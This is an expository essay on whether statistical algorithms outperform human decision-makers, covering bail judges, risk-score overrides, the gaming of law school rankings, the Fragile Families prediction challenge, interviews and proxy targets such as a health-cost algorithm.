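Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones to find out whether judges were tolerating risk or failing to recognise it. A defendant's judge depends on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, on average, within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. If judges rank defendants by risk and differ only in how much risk they accept, a strict judge should detain everyone a lenient judge would, plus the riskiest of the people the lenient judge would release.

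In a simplified example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. An analyst then takes the lenient judge's 90 and hypothetically detains the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest. If six of those ten missed court, only 12 of the remaining 80 did, three fewer than under the strict judge with the same number in jail. This calculation uses only known outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 and the records show who missed court.

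In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants and the strictest fifth about 61 per cent. The table shows what the stricter judges achieved compared with the most lenient fifth, and what the algorithm could have achieved by choosing the extra people to detain.

| Group of judges | Extra defendants detained | Fall in missed court dates | Fall if the algorithm had chosen the same number | Extra detention the algorithm needed for the judges' result |
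|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

The second most lenient fifth of judges could have found all their extra detainees among the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The rest had lower predicted risk, while many riskier defendants went free. This is hard to explain by a high tolerance for risk, and suggests that the judges ranked defendants badly.

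In this comparison, however, the algorithm's choices were added to those of the lenient judges, who had already jailed 17.1 per cent of defendants. Those judges might have been unusually good at noticing danger signs that the records omit. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a second algorithm only on people whom the lenient judges had released. If the judges had this skill, the people they released would be safer than others with similar records, and the second algorithm would underestimate how often defendants released by stricter judges missed court. Its forecasts were about right on average.

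### Letting the algorithm make every decision

An algorithm that made every decision would release some of the people judges jailed, so the researchers could no longer avoid the missing outcomes. They filled in those outcomes with the outcomes of released defendants who looked the same in the records, a step that can go wrong, as the tattoo example shows.

In this simulation, out of every 1,000 defendants, judges release 736, of whom about 113 miss court. Releasing the same number in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest, would reduce the 113 to about 85, the 24.7 per cent fall. Alternatively, the court could detain 154 people instead of 264 and have the same number miss court. The published article reports this fall in detention as 41.9 per cent. The algorithm also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases.

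To test how much their results depended on the filled-in outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues made the very pessimistic assumption that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court if released. The algorithm still kept 58.3 per cent of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2 per cent of its reduction in detention, leaving reductions of about 14 and 19 per cent. These gains remained because most of the algorithm's benefit comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and the records show what those people did.

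Results were similar but smaller in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. There the algorithm predicted both missed court dates and rearrests. It could have reduced these by 18.8 per cent at the same release rate, or detained 24.5 per cent fewer people with the same number of missed court dates and rearrests. In New York, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, also outperformed the judges. The gains from machine learning were 25 per cent larger, so the much simpler method would have achieved most of the improvement.

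Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict whether judges would release a defendant, without using data on what defendants did afterwards. Releasing people in the order of these predictions worked much better than the judges' actual decisions. This algorithm is the model of the judge that Dawes described, built from hundreds of thousands of decisions. If what judges saw in court had helped them on balance, a model that lacked this information should have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the judges were responding to noise, such as their own mood or a defendant's appearance. But the model pools many judges' decisions, so part of its advantage probably comes from averaging out their disagreements, as a panel of judges would.

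Release decisions are only indirect evidence of what judges predict. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe an older study in which judges recorded their predictions directly. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. The correlation between their predictions and the defendants' reoffending over the next 20 years was about 0.2. This isn't a clean test either, because the judges were sentencing the defendants, and the sentences may have changed who reoffended. Still, it suggests that the weak results in New York aren't just due to the way economists infer predictions from decisions.

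### Mistakes or other aims

Kleinberg and colleagues caution that judges may have aims other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so an algorithm could do better on that outcome but worse on the judge's other aims. They call this problem omitted payoff bias, and chose to study bail because the law there gives judges an unusually narrow task. They say it would be foolish to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, which has other purposes that the data don't measure.

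On bail, the objection that judges may have other aims is weak. They might care more about violence than about missed court dates, whatever the law requires, but people who miss court are also more likely to be rearrested. An algorithm that predicted only missed court dates would have reduced rearrests for violent crime by 15 per cent at the judges' release rate. An algorithm trained to predict murder, rape and robbery would have reduced rearrests for those crimes by 57.3 per cent and still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

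Judges might also want to avoid widening racial disparities. Under their decisions, 88.9 per cent of the people in jail belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. The algorithm didn't use race, but its main version would have raised the share slightly, to 90.1 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues report that adjusting its ranking of defendants could reduce missed court dates, detention and racial disparities at the same time. Another test of judges' decisions, which again used cases assigned almost at random, compared black and white defendants who had only just qualified for release. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain that the two groups would be rearrested equally often if judges held everyone to the same standard. The black defendants were rearrested less often, which suggests that judges held them to a stricter standard.

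It is harder to rule out that judges were considering whether jail was proportionate to the charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, note that the New York judges' apparent errors followed the current charge. They were most likely to release a high-risk defendant if the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as risky if it was serious. The judges may have mistakenly given too much weight to the most prominent fact in the file. But a judge might also know that a shoplifter will probably miss court and still think two months in jail is too much. New York law didn't require judges to weigh that, but they may have done so anyway.

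In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan allows for such differences in aims by testing, in effect, whether any consistent set of aims could justify a judge's decisions. Suppose two groups of defendants face the same charge, but one is older. A strict judge releases some of the older group, and 40 per cent of those released miss court. The same judge detains 50 of 100 younger defendants. A lenient colleague releases 90 of 100 similar younger defendants, and 5 of those released miss court. Even if the other ten would all have missed it, the total would be 15 in 100, so at most 15 of the strict judge's 50 detainees (30 per cent) would have missed court. The strict judge has therefore jailed a group with at most a 30 per cent risk while releasing one with a 40 per cent risk. No view about the harm of jail can justify that unless the harm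 depends on age. Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of the New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share may be higher, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he also found that using an algorithm only where judges make such mistakes would improve on their decisions, whereas the benefit of using it everywhere depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error.

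Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer applied similar methods to doctors in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). Doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack, and only tested patients get a result. But untested patients, unlike jailed defendants, go home, and their later records may show a heart attack or a death. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested patients whom an algorithm could identify as low-risk and who gained nothing from the test, but also failed to test high-risk patients who went on to suffer serious harm. They also used differences in how often doctors tested from one shift to the next as a natural experiment, much like the one with lenient and strict judges, and it supported the same conclusion. Doctors who simply tested too much or too little would tend to err in one direction, so making both errors suggests that they misjudge who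 is at risk. The doctors seemed to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

### Judges who already have a score

Even if judges rank defendants badly on their own, they might still improve an algorithm's recommendations by correcting its worst errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to give bail judges a risk score. The score came with a recommendation to release or detain, which the judge could override. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

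To separate skill from severity, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants is compared with a rule that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. The comparison measures misconduct among released defendants, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to be more lenient will have the same misconduct rate as the rule. The judge's rate will be lower if they are better than the algorithm at spotting risk, and higher if they are worse.

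The rule would release some people whom judges detained, so the selective labels problem arises again. The researchers again use differences between judges to address it. Suppose that 12 per cent of those released commit misconduct when judges release 80 per cent of the low-scoring group, and 13 per cent do when judges release 90 per cent. A straight line through these points gives 14 per cent for an imaginary judge who releases the whole group. The estimate depends on how one extends the line, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results from several methods, including one that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and set bounds on the rest.

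On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the average rate. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. These figures are from the 2023 version, and the journal article, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), gives the same 90/10 split.

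The study tests synergy, and most of the judges failed because the algorithm alone would have done better. It doesn't test augmentation, since all the judges had the score and nobody knows how well they would have decided without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covered only 62 judges, so the 10 per cent who succeeded were about six people.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar in the records. The two groups differed in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed their model, while the others did worse than theirs. The better judges therefore showed insight beyond a formula, which is labelled *C* in the lens model. Averaging *C* over all 62 judges would have hidden this difference.

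Case reports, which the algorithm had not used, give some idea of how the two groups decided. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to aggravating factors that predict a lot. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they became more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk on paper, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay.

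Some of the better judges' success may have come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They relied less on money bail and more often set conditions such as counselling or addiction treatment. If treatment helps people stay out of trouble, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct without being any better at forecasting who would have offended. That would be a good reason to keep the judge, but it would not show that the judge could tell whose score was wrong.

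A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would need to track each judge's results over many cases to identify them. The better judges had much the same demographics, political affiliations and years of experience as the rest, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges which facts to consider, which might be easier, but they haven't shown that it works.

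They also cite studies of overrides in other professions. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of doctors' departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, which may mean that experts know when the guidelines don't apply.

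### Judges with different rules

The model of the New York judges treats them as all following one rule imperfectly, but they may be following different rules, each quite faithfully. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues looked for such rules in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, or required money.

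For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues generated every simple decision tree that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. The researchers set aside the decisions that none of a magistrate's trees could predict, about 18 per cent of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions. The fit is partly a product of the method, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that the trees could not predict.

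The rules differed widely between magistrates. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate's decision was the same as their own earlier one 76 per cent of the time, but the same as another magistrate's only about 55 per cent of the time. For one pair of magistrates, the models of their decisions gave different results for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or younger. Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, found that New York judges didn't seem to disagree much about how to rank defendants. But they compared large groups of judges, in which individual differences tend to cancel out.

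If this is typical, much of the noise in bail decisions comes from differences between judges, and less from individual judges being inconsistent. A shared guideline might then remove much of it without machine learning. But a guideline only improves decisions if it is a good one, and Manchanda and colleagues had no data on what defendants did after release.

The researchers read the records of 100 of the unpredictable decisions and describe them all as noise. Some were errors on the forms. In others, the magistrate knew something that the dataset left out, such as charges in another county or how badly a victim had been hurt. One magistrate learned that a man who had missed court had been in custody elsewhere at the time, and granted him a personal bond. This closely resembles Meehl's broken leg, and it would be odd to call it noise when assessing the magistrate. Without data on outcomes,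 nobody can tell how often such facts led to better decisions.

### Judges' reactions to a tool

The simulated gains in New York all assume that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that only trials could show the actual effect. They describe one possible tool that would alert judges who were about to release a very risky defendant, much as a car warns a driver who is drifting out of lane. It could reduce missed court dates by nearly 5 per cent while detaining one more defendant in every hundred. If judges overrode the tool badly, the gains would shrink, but if they overrode it only when they had information the tool lacked, the gains could be larger than in the simulation. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that, for most judges, the gains would be more likely to shrink.

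A recommendation can also change decisions without telling the judge anything new about the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations work partly by changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly. A simulation that only replaces one set of predictions with another does not capture this effect.

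The tool in the New York simulation was also more complex than most that courts use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most existing risk scores use older statistical methods, and the only machine-learning tool they found in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. They conclude that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results and that real tools have at most a modest effect on decisions. In the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judges followed the score's recommendations about 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates did not change significantly.

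## Whether numbers crowd out qualitative judgement

The algorithm in the New York bail study used facts that courts keep in a database, and Kleinberg and colleagues tested it mainly on missed court dates, which courts also record. Solove and Matsumi object to decisions built in this way. They argue that when an institution relies on numbers, the things it can't easily count drop out, and that this changes the decision itself. The argument is older than machine learning, and they draw on writers about state planning, jury trials and the history of statistics to make it. It goes roughly like this:

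1. An institution collects the facts that it can code in a standard form.
2. Coding removes the context that gave those facts their meaning.
3. A common scale makes unlike things comparable.
4. Measured factors then outweigh unmeasured ones.

### How a law school becomes a number

One of Solove and Matsumi's examples is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. A formula produces the ranking, but people decide what to do about it, so the example shows how numbers affect human decisions too.

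The ranking starts with a selection of facts. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which Solove and Matsumi quote, James Scott argues that institutions make the world "legible" by narrowing their view to a few aspects they can measure. A magazine can't observe classes at every law school, but it can ask how many graduates found jobs. The selection also reflects somebody's interests. In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of the international classification of diseases and injuries. It has separate codes for falls from a bed, a chair, a wheelchair and a commode, but it divides falls in the natural world only into falls from a cliff and "other" falls, which suits cities better than farms.

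Nguyen argues that data loses context because it is meant for people who don't share that context. He gives each student essay both paragraphs of comments and a letter grade. The comments can take account of what the student was trying to do and of hours of discussion in class. A dean or an employer who has never met the student can do little with thousands of such comments, but can easily average the grades. The grade is useful to strangers because it doesn't depend on the context, so more careful data collection would not solve the problem. Stephen Downes, a blogger on education, objects that this is true only of data pooled from many people in different settings, and that data about one person in one setting keeps its context. He has a point, but anyone who allocates jobs or university places has to compare people from different settings.

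The U.S. News law school ranking could once count a job at a beauty salon the same as a job at a law firm. U.S. News and the American Bar Association later toughened the reporting rules, according to GSRA's *engines of anxiety* (2016). In the same piece, the sociologist Michael Sauder, who studied the rankings with Wendy Espeland, says schools find a way to game each improved measure. The tougher rules also restore only one piece of context and don't show whether a graduate at a law firm had hoped to become a public defender.

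A ranking formula puts different qualities on one scale, which sociologists call commensuration. Suppose a ranking gives up to 60 points for job placement and 40 for test scores. A school with 90 per cent on placement and 70 per cent on tests gets 54 + 28 = 82 points. Another with 80 and 85 per cent gets 48 + 34 = 82. Ten percentage points on placement are worth the same as 15 on tests. Any formula of this kind sets such an exchange rate, even if nobody has argued for it.

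The last step matters most to Solove and Matsumi. Sauder and Espeland interviewed 137 law school administrators and teachers, and ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank and that rank had become a key element in their decisions. The University of Iowa's Obermann Center (2013), describing about 170 interviews, adds that schools were changing their services, scholarships and even their missions.

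Rankings could crowd out an admissions officer's judgement. Suppose a ranking counts the median test score of each year's entrants, and a law school wants a median of 160. Admitting an applicant with 159 hurts the median as much as admitting one with 140, because both scores are below 160. The officer might prefer the applicant with 159, who has spent ten years as a nurse and wants to practise medical law, but the ranking gives the officer a reason to take someone with 161 instead.

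Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* found that between 1996 and 2003 a school's rank had significant effects on applicants' choices and on the school's own admissions decisions. Some differences in rank were small and statistically random, but a school that rose by luck could attract stronger applicants, whose scores would then help justify its new position. An analyst who checked only whether the ranking predicted the quality of the next year's students might have concluded it was accurate.

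The evidence of changed priorities comes largely from law school staff, who have reasons to resent a ranking. It also doesn't show that applicants chose better when they had only reputation and word of mouth to guide them. Nguyen, who criticizes public metrics, calls the demand for them a powerful tool against bias and corruption.

### Lost information and changed questions

The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that coding discards information that would have improved a prediction, and the second is that relying on numbers changes which question an institution answers. Tests of accuracy help assess the first claim but not the second, because an institution could predict an outcome perfectly when it should have been predicting a different one.

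Both claims appear in Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), a law review article that Solove and Matsumi quote. Tribe was replying to Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who had proposed that jurors use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In their invented case, someone has stabbed a woman, and there is evidence that she had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before. The knife bears a palm print like his, of a kind found on at most one person in a thousand. Let X be the proposition that he used the knife to kill her, and E the discovery of the print. The theorem gives

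P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not-X) × P(not-X)]

Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that the killer would certainly leave a matching print and that an innocent man's print would match only by coincidence, with a probability of 0.001. A juror who put the probability of guilt at 0.25 before hearing about the print would then raise it to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75), or 0.997.

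Tribe pointed out that a killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and that someone might have framed the boyfriend by planting his knife. If there is a one in ten chance that the killer leaves no matching print, and a one in ten chance of a frame-up if the boyfriend is innocent, the calculated probability that he is guilty falls to 0.75. Tribe suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had missed the possibility of a frame-up because it was awkward to fit into the formula. He concluded that quantifying some of the evidence may produce more mistakes than quantifying none.

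Nearly all of that fall comes from the possibility of a frame-up. The chance of gloves or wiping alone would leave the answer at 0.997 to three decimal places. If the chance of a frame-up were one in a hundred, the answer would be about 0.96. A juror would therefore have to estimate the chance of a frame-up without any evidence for it, which supports Tribe's case against using the formula in court. But he showed how much the omission mattered by putting numbers on it, and he acknowledged in a footnote that mathematics is useful for exposing such distortions. He also allowed that a professional body with enough time and skill might learn to avoid them. A pretrial agency that uses the same tool for years is closer to such a body than a jury is.

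Tribe's other point holds even if the 0.997 is correct. It would be the probability that the boyfriend used the knife to kill, not that he was guilty of murder, which also depends on what he intended. Tribe expected jurors to keep returning to the impressive number and pay less attention to intent. He offered no experimental evidence for this, though a later experiment found that risk scores can shift the weight people give to risk. He also thought this problem would be easier to correct than the others, by giving the jury special instructions.

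Nguyen gives an example in which changing the question makes success look like failure. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that international efforts against sex trafficking had come to rely on a measure based on how many traffickers each country convicted. A country that reduced poverty might have less trafficking and so fewer traffickers to convict, and the measure would then count against it. Something similar can happen when designers train an algorithm. Nguyen cites a case in which administrators defined "student success" by measures such as graduation and drop-out rates, leaving out mental health and friendships. More data would not have made graduation the right target, though it would have helped the algorithm predict graduation.

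### Twelve thousand facts about each child

One way to test the claim about lost information is to code as much as possible about people's lives and see how well it predicts what happens to them. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed parents, teachers and, at age nine, the children. They also gave the children tests and recorded what they saw in each home and neighbourhood.

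Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, turned the study into a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two concerned the child (school grades and grit), two the household (eviction and material hardship), and two the main carer (being laid off and taking part in job training). The 160 teams that made valid entries could train their models on the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The score was

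R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions / squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best score for grades, 0.19, means the typical error was only a tenth smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child (the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9). A model with four variables did nearly as well, using the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

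These results are less unusual than they sound. In the hiring studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.19. Scores for some of the other outcomes were low partly because those outcomes were rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring accuracy, notes that only 6 per cent of families in the training data were evicted, while 21 per cent of carers were laid off, which makes the scores hard to compare. Suppose a model correctly identified a tenth of families as having a 20 per cent risk of eviction, when the risk for everyone else was 4.4 per cent. Its R² would be only about 0.04. A charity could still use it to decide which families to call, but a landlord who used it to turn people away would usually be wrong, because four-fifths of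 the families it flagged would keep their homes.

The Challenge alone can't tell us whether the numbers left out something important. The survey might have missed it, the teams might not have known how to use what they had, or much of the child's future might still have been undecided at nine. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated by interviewing 73 people in 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model had predicted. They divide the error into two parts:

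expected squared error = variation among people with identical records + squared error in estimating the average for such people

They call the variation irreducible error because a better algorithm can't remove it using the same variables, though recording something new about each person could reduce it. The remaining error is learning error, which comes from having too few cases, or too little knowledge, to work out what the records imply.

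The interviews provided examples of irreducible error. Bella's father died unexpectedly after the survey's last questions at age nine, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles took his online classes in the basement for one term and played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the model had predicted 3.15. Neither case supports the claim about lost information, since even a perceptive teacher who knew the children well at nine couldn't have foreseen these events.

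Two other cases do support it. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and her grandparents helped to get her into a better school. The survey had not measured this support, and the model predicted an average of 3.04 when hers was 3.75. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In her interview she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her average was 1.25, well below the predicted 2.71. A child who was only distant from her mother could have been given the same code, so the record leaves out the conflict Hennessey described.

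But Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The data left out that one child had a wealthy mentor from another state, and that another had a landlord who built a gym in the basement. Adding such facts would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error. A model with 1,000 variables that also allows each pair to interact has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children to train on. An expert who knew which facts matter might shorten the list of variables, but Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that anybody knows this about the course of people's lives.

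The families also knew how things had turned out when they told their stories, though the lead interviewers didn't know the children's actual or predicted grades, which helped to prevent leading questions. To learn whether a kind neighbour predicts good grades, researchers would have to ask how many of the children who did badly also had one.

### Interviews that made predictions worse

An interviewer can ask an applicant about a neighbour or a family quarrel without needing a category to code it under, but this may not help the interviewer predict. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students predict other students' future grades and found that interviews made the predictions worse.

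Dana and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is sensemaking, interviewers' ability to turn almost any answers into a coherent impression. The other is dilution, in which people give weight to information that predicts nothing and so give less weight to information that is predictive. In one of their three studies, participants watched a "random" interview, which by design was not a valid guide to the person, and still made sense of it. In another, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

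An interview can make predictions worse even when it contains real information. Suppose past grades have a correlation of 0.6 with future grades, the interviewer's impression has a correlation of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. If the interviewer puts both on the same scale and weights them equally, the predictions have a correlation of (0.6 + 0.2)/√2, or about 0.57, with future grades, which is worse than using past grades alone. At the best weights, with grades counting three times as much as the impression, the correlation is about 0.63. If the impression is worthless, equal weighting lowers the correlation to 0.42.

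So the finding shows that people tend to give qualitative facts too much weight, not that those facts are useless for prediction. It also comes from students predicting grades, for which past grades are an unusually good guide. An interview might do less harm when the rest of the file contains little useful information. Some people also make good use of facts outside the file, as the best tenth of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues seem to have done.

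### Replies to the argument

If interviews mislead because people weight them badly, an employer can keep the interviewer and let a formula combine the interviewer's rating with the other facts. Einhorn did much the same with the features that doctors coded in biopsies. Language models can now read comments and interview notes directly, which avoids some of the coding. A rating still loses the reasons behind it, as Nguyen's letter grades do. But if the aim is only to predict, using a formula this way is a good answer to the claim about lost information, because the formula still includes what a person noticed and weights it by how well it predicted outcomes in past cases.

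It is a weaker answer to the claim about changed questions. A university could add a rating for unusual promise to its formula, but someone would have to decide, for all applicants at once, how many exam marks a point of promise is worth. Solove and Matsumi say that admissions officers also want a balanced class, with a variety of interests and some exceptions for special cases, and that this is hard for machines. That is true of a program that scores each applicant separately, because the value of a third oboist depends on whether the university has already admitted two. But a program that chooses the whole class at once could easily follow an instruction to include at least ten musicians. Deciding that the number should be ten is harder. An admissions committee may not start with a number either, but its members can argue about actual applicants and work out what they value as they go.

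Defenders of algorithms can also reply that people simplify too. Solove and Matsumi concede that people facing a difficult qualitative judgement often take shortcuts, frequently with the help of numbers. Short decision trees matched most of the Harris County magistrates' bail decisions. If a person already follows a crude rule, replacing it with a written formula may lose very little information, and the formula can at least be consistent.

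That doesn't answer the complaint that numbers change people's aims. The law school ranking suggests that the complaint applies to the Better Together Argument as well. The magazine gave applicants and schools an extra piece of information and left the decisions to them. Yet the schools began to pursue a higher rank, sometimes sacrificing their earlier aims. The premise that people decide better with more information depends on the assumption that the information won't change what they are trying to achieve.

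Another reply is that critics compare real machines with an idealised human. In Nguyen's example, the comments on an essay come from a teacher who has spent hours talking with the student, but an admissions officer may never have met the applicant. Nguyen also cites the historian Lorraine Daston, who argues that institutions began replacing discretion with explicit rules long before computers, so that cheaper and less skilled workers could do the job. The realistic alternative to an algorithm may therefore be a clerk following explicit rules.

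There are also good reasons for such rules. Any officer with a breathalyser can apply a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent and get about the same result, even though some people are unfit to drive below the limit and others are fit to drive above it. Nguyen accepts that trusting people's discretion has risks too, including personal bias and corruption, and recommends using each kind of method to check the other.

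The appeal to how people actually decide is a persuasive reply to the claim that numbers lose information. Critics would need to show that the people making these decisions notice useful facts and weigh them well, and the evidence from interviews suggests that they often don't. The appeal is weaker against the claim that numbers change the questions officials ask. A caseworker who predicts badly can still ask whether a family deserves help, a question that a forecast of eviction doesn't address. But critics also need evidence that real officials ask such questions, and it can be hard to tell from their decisions, as it was with the New York bail judges.

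## Whether decisions about people have a right answer

To compare a judge with a formula, researchers have to know which was right. They can check a forecast of rearrest against later police records, but Solove and Matsumi object that many other decisions about people can't be checked this way. Whether someone committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long their sentence should be depends on what punishment is for, so Solove and Matsumi would ask whether the sentence is just rather than whether it is accurate.

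The right sentence for a young defendant depends on the purpose of punishment. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so a judge who wants to prevent crime by locking up likely reoffenders has a reason to give a 20-year-old a longer sentence than a 45-year-old for the same burglary. A judge who thinks punishment should match blame might give the 20-year-old less, because young people have less self-control. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes a study of Virginia judges by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. The judges had risk scores, but gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30 per cent shorter than those of older defendants at the same risk level, so they seem to have leaned towards the second view. A researcher who assessed sentences only by how much reoffending they prevented would count this leniency as a mistake.

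Courts want more than accuracy even when they decide guilt. They require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they think a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, so they let more guilty people go free than they would if they convicted everyone who was probably guilty. In the terms of the invented court, real courts set *w* well below 1.

Some answers can be wrong even when a decision has no single right answer. Hardly any theory of punishment supports a longer sentence because the defendant is black or the judge slept badly. An evaluator can also measure results for each aim separately, such as how many crimes an arrangement prevents and how much time people spend in prison, and leave the weighting to a legislature. If one arrangement does worse than another on every aim, people can reject it without agreeing on the weights.

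### Proxies

Developers train an algorithm on a proxy when nobody has recorded the outcome they care about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines eight important systems, and the table shows the proxies used in five of them.

| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk if released before trial | Rearrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
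| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment, or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether someone assessed the user as high-risk |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs |

Foster care placement is itself an official decision. A tool that predicts placement well is predicting what child welfare agencies and courts will do, including any mistakes they make consistently.

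The best-documented failure of a proxy involves the last system in the table. American health systems use such tools to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra-care programmes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients because black patients had less access to care.

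Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. One can easily see a specialist and will cost 10,000 dollars next year, while the other can't and will cost 6,000. An algorithm that forecasts both sums perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need of help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the real algorithm predicted costs equally well for black and white patients. Comparing the accuracy of its forecasts by race would therefore not have revealed the problem.

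Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. They later developed a fairer, more accurate version. The case supports Solove and Matsumi's warning that accuracy can be the wrong test, because the algorithm accurately predicted the wrong thing. But it doesn't show that the decision had no right answer, since the researchers could tell that the scores were misleading by using a better measure of how ill the patients were.

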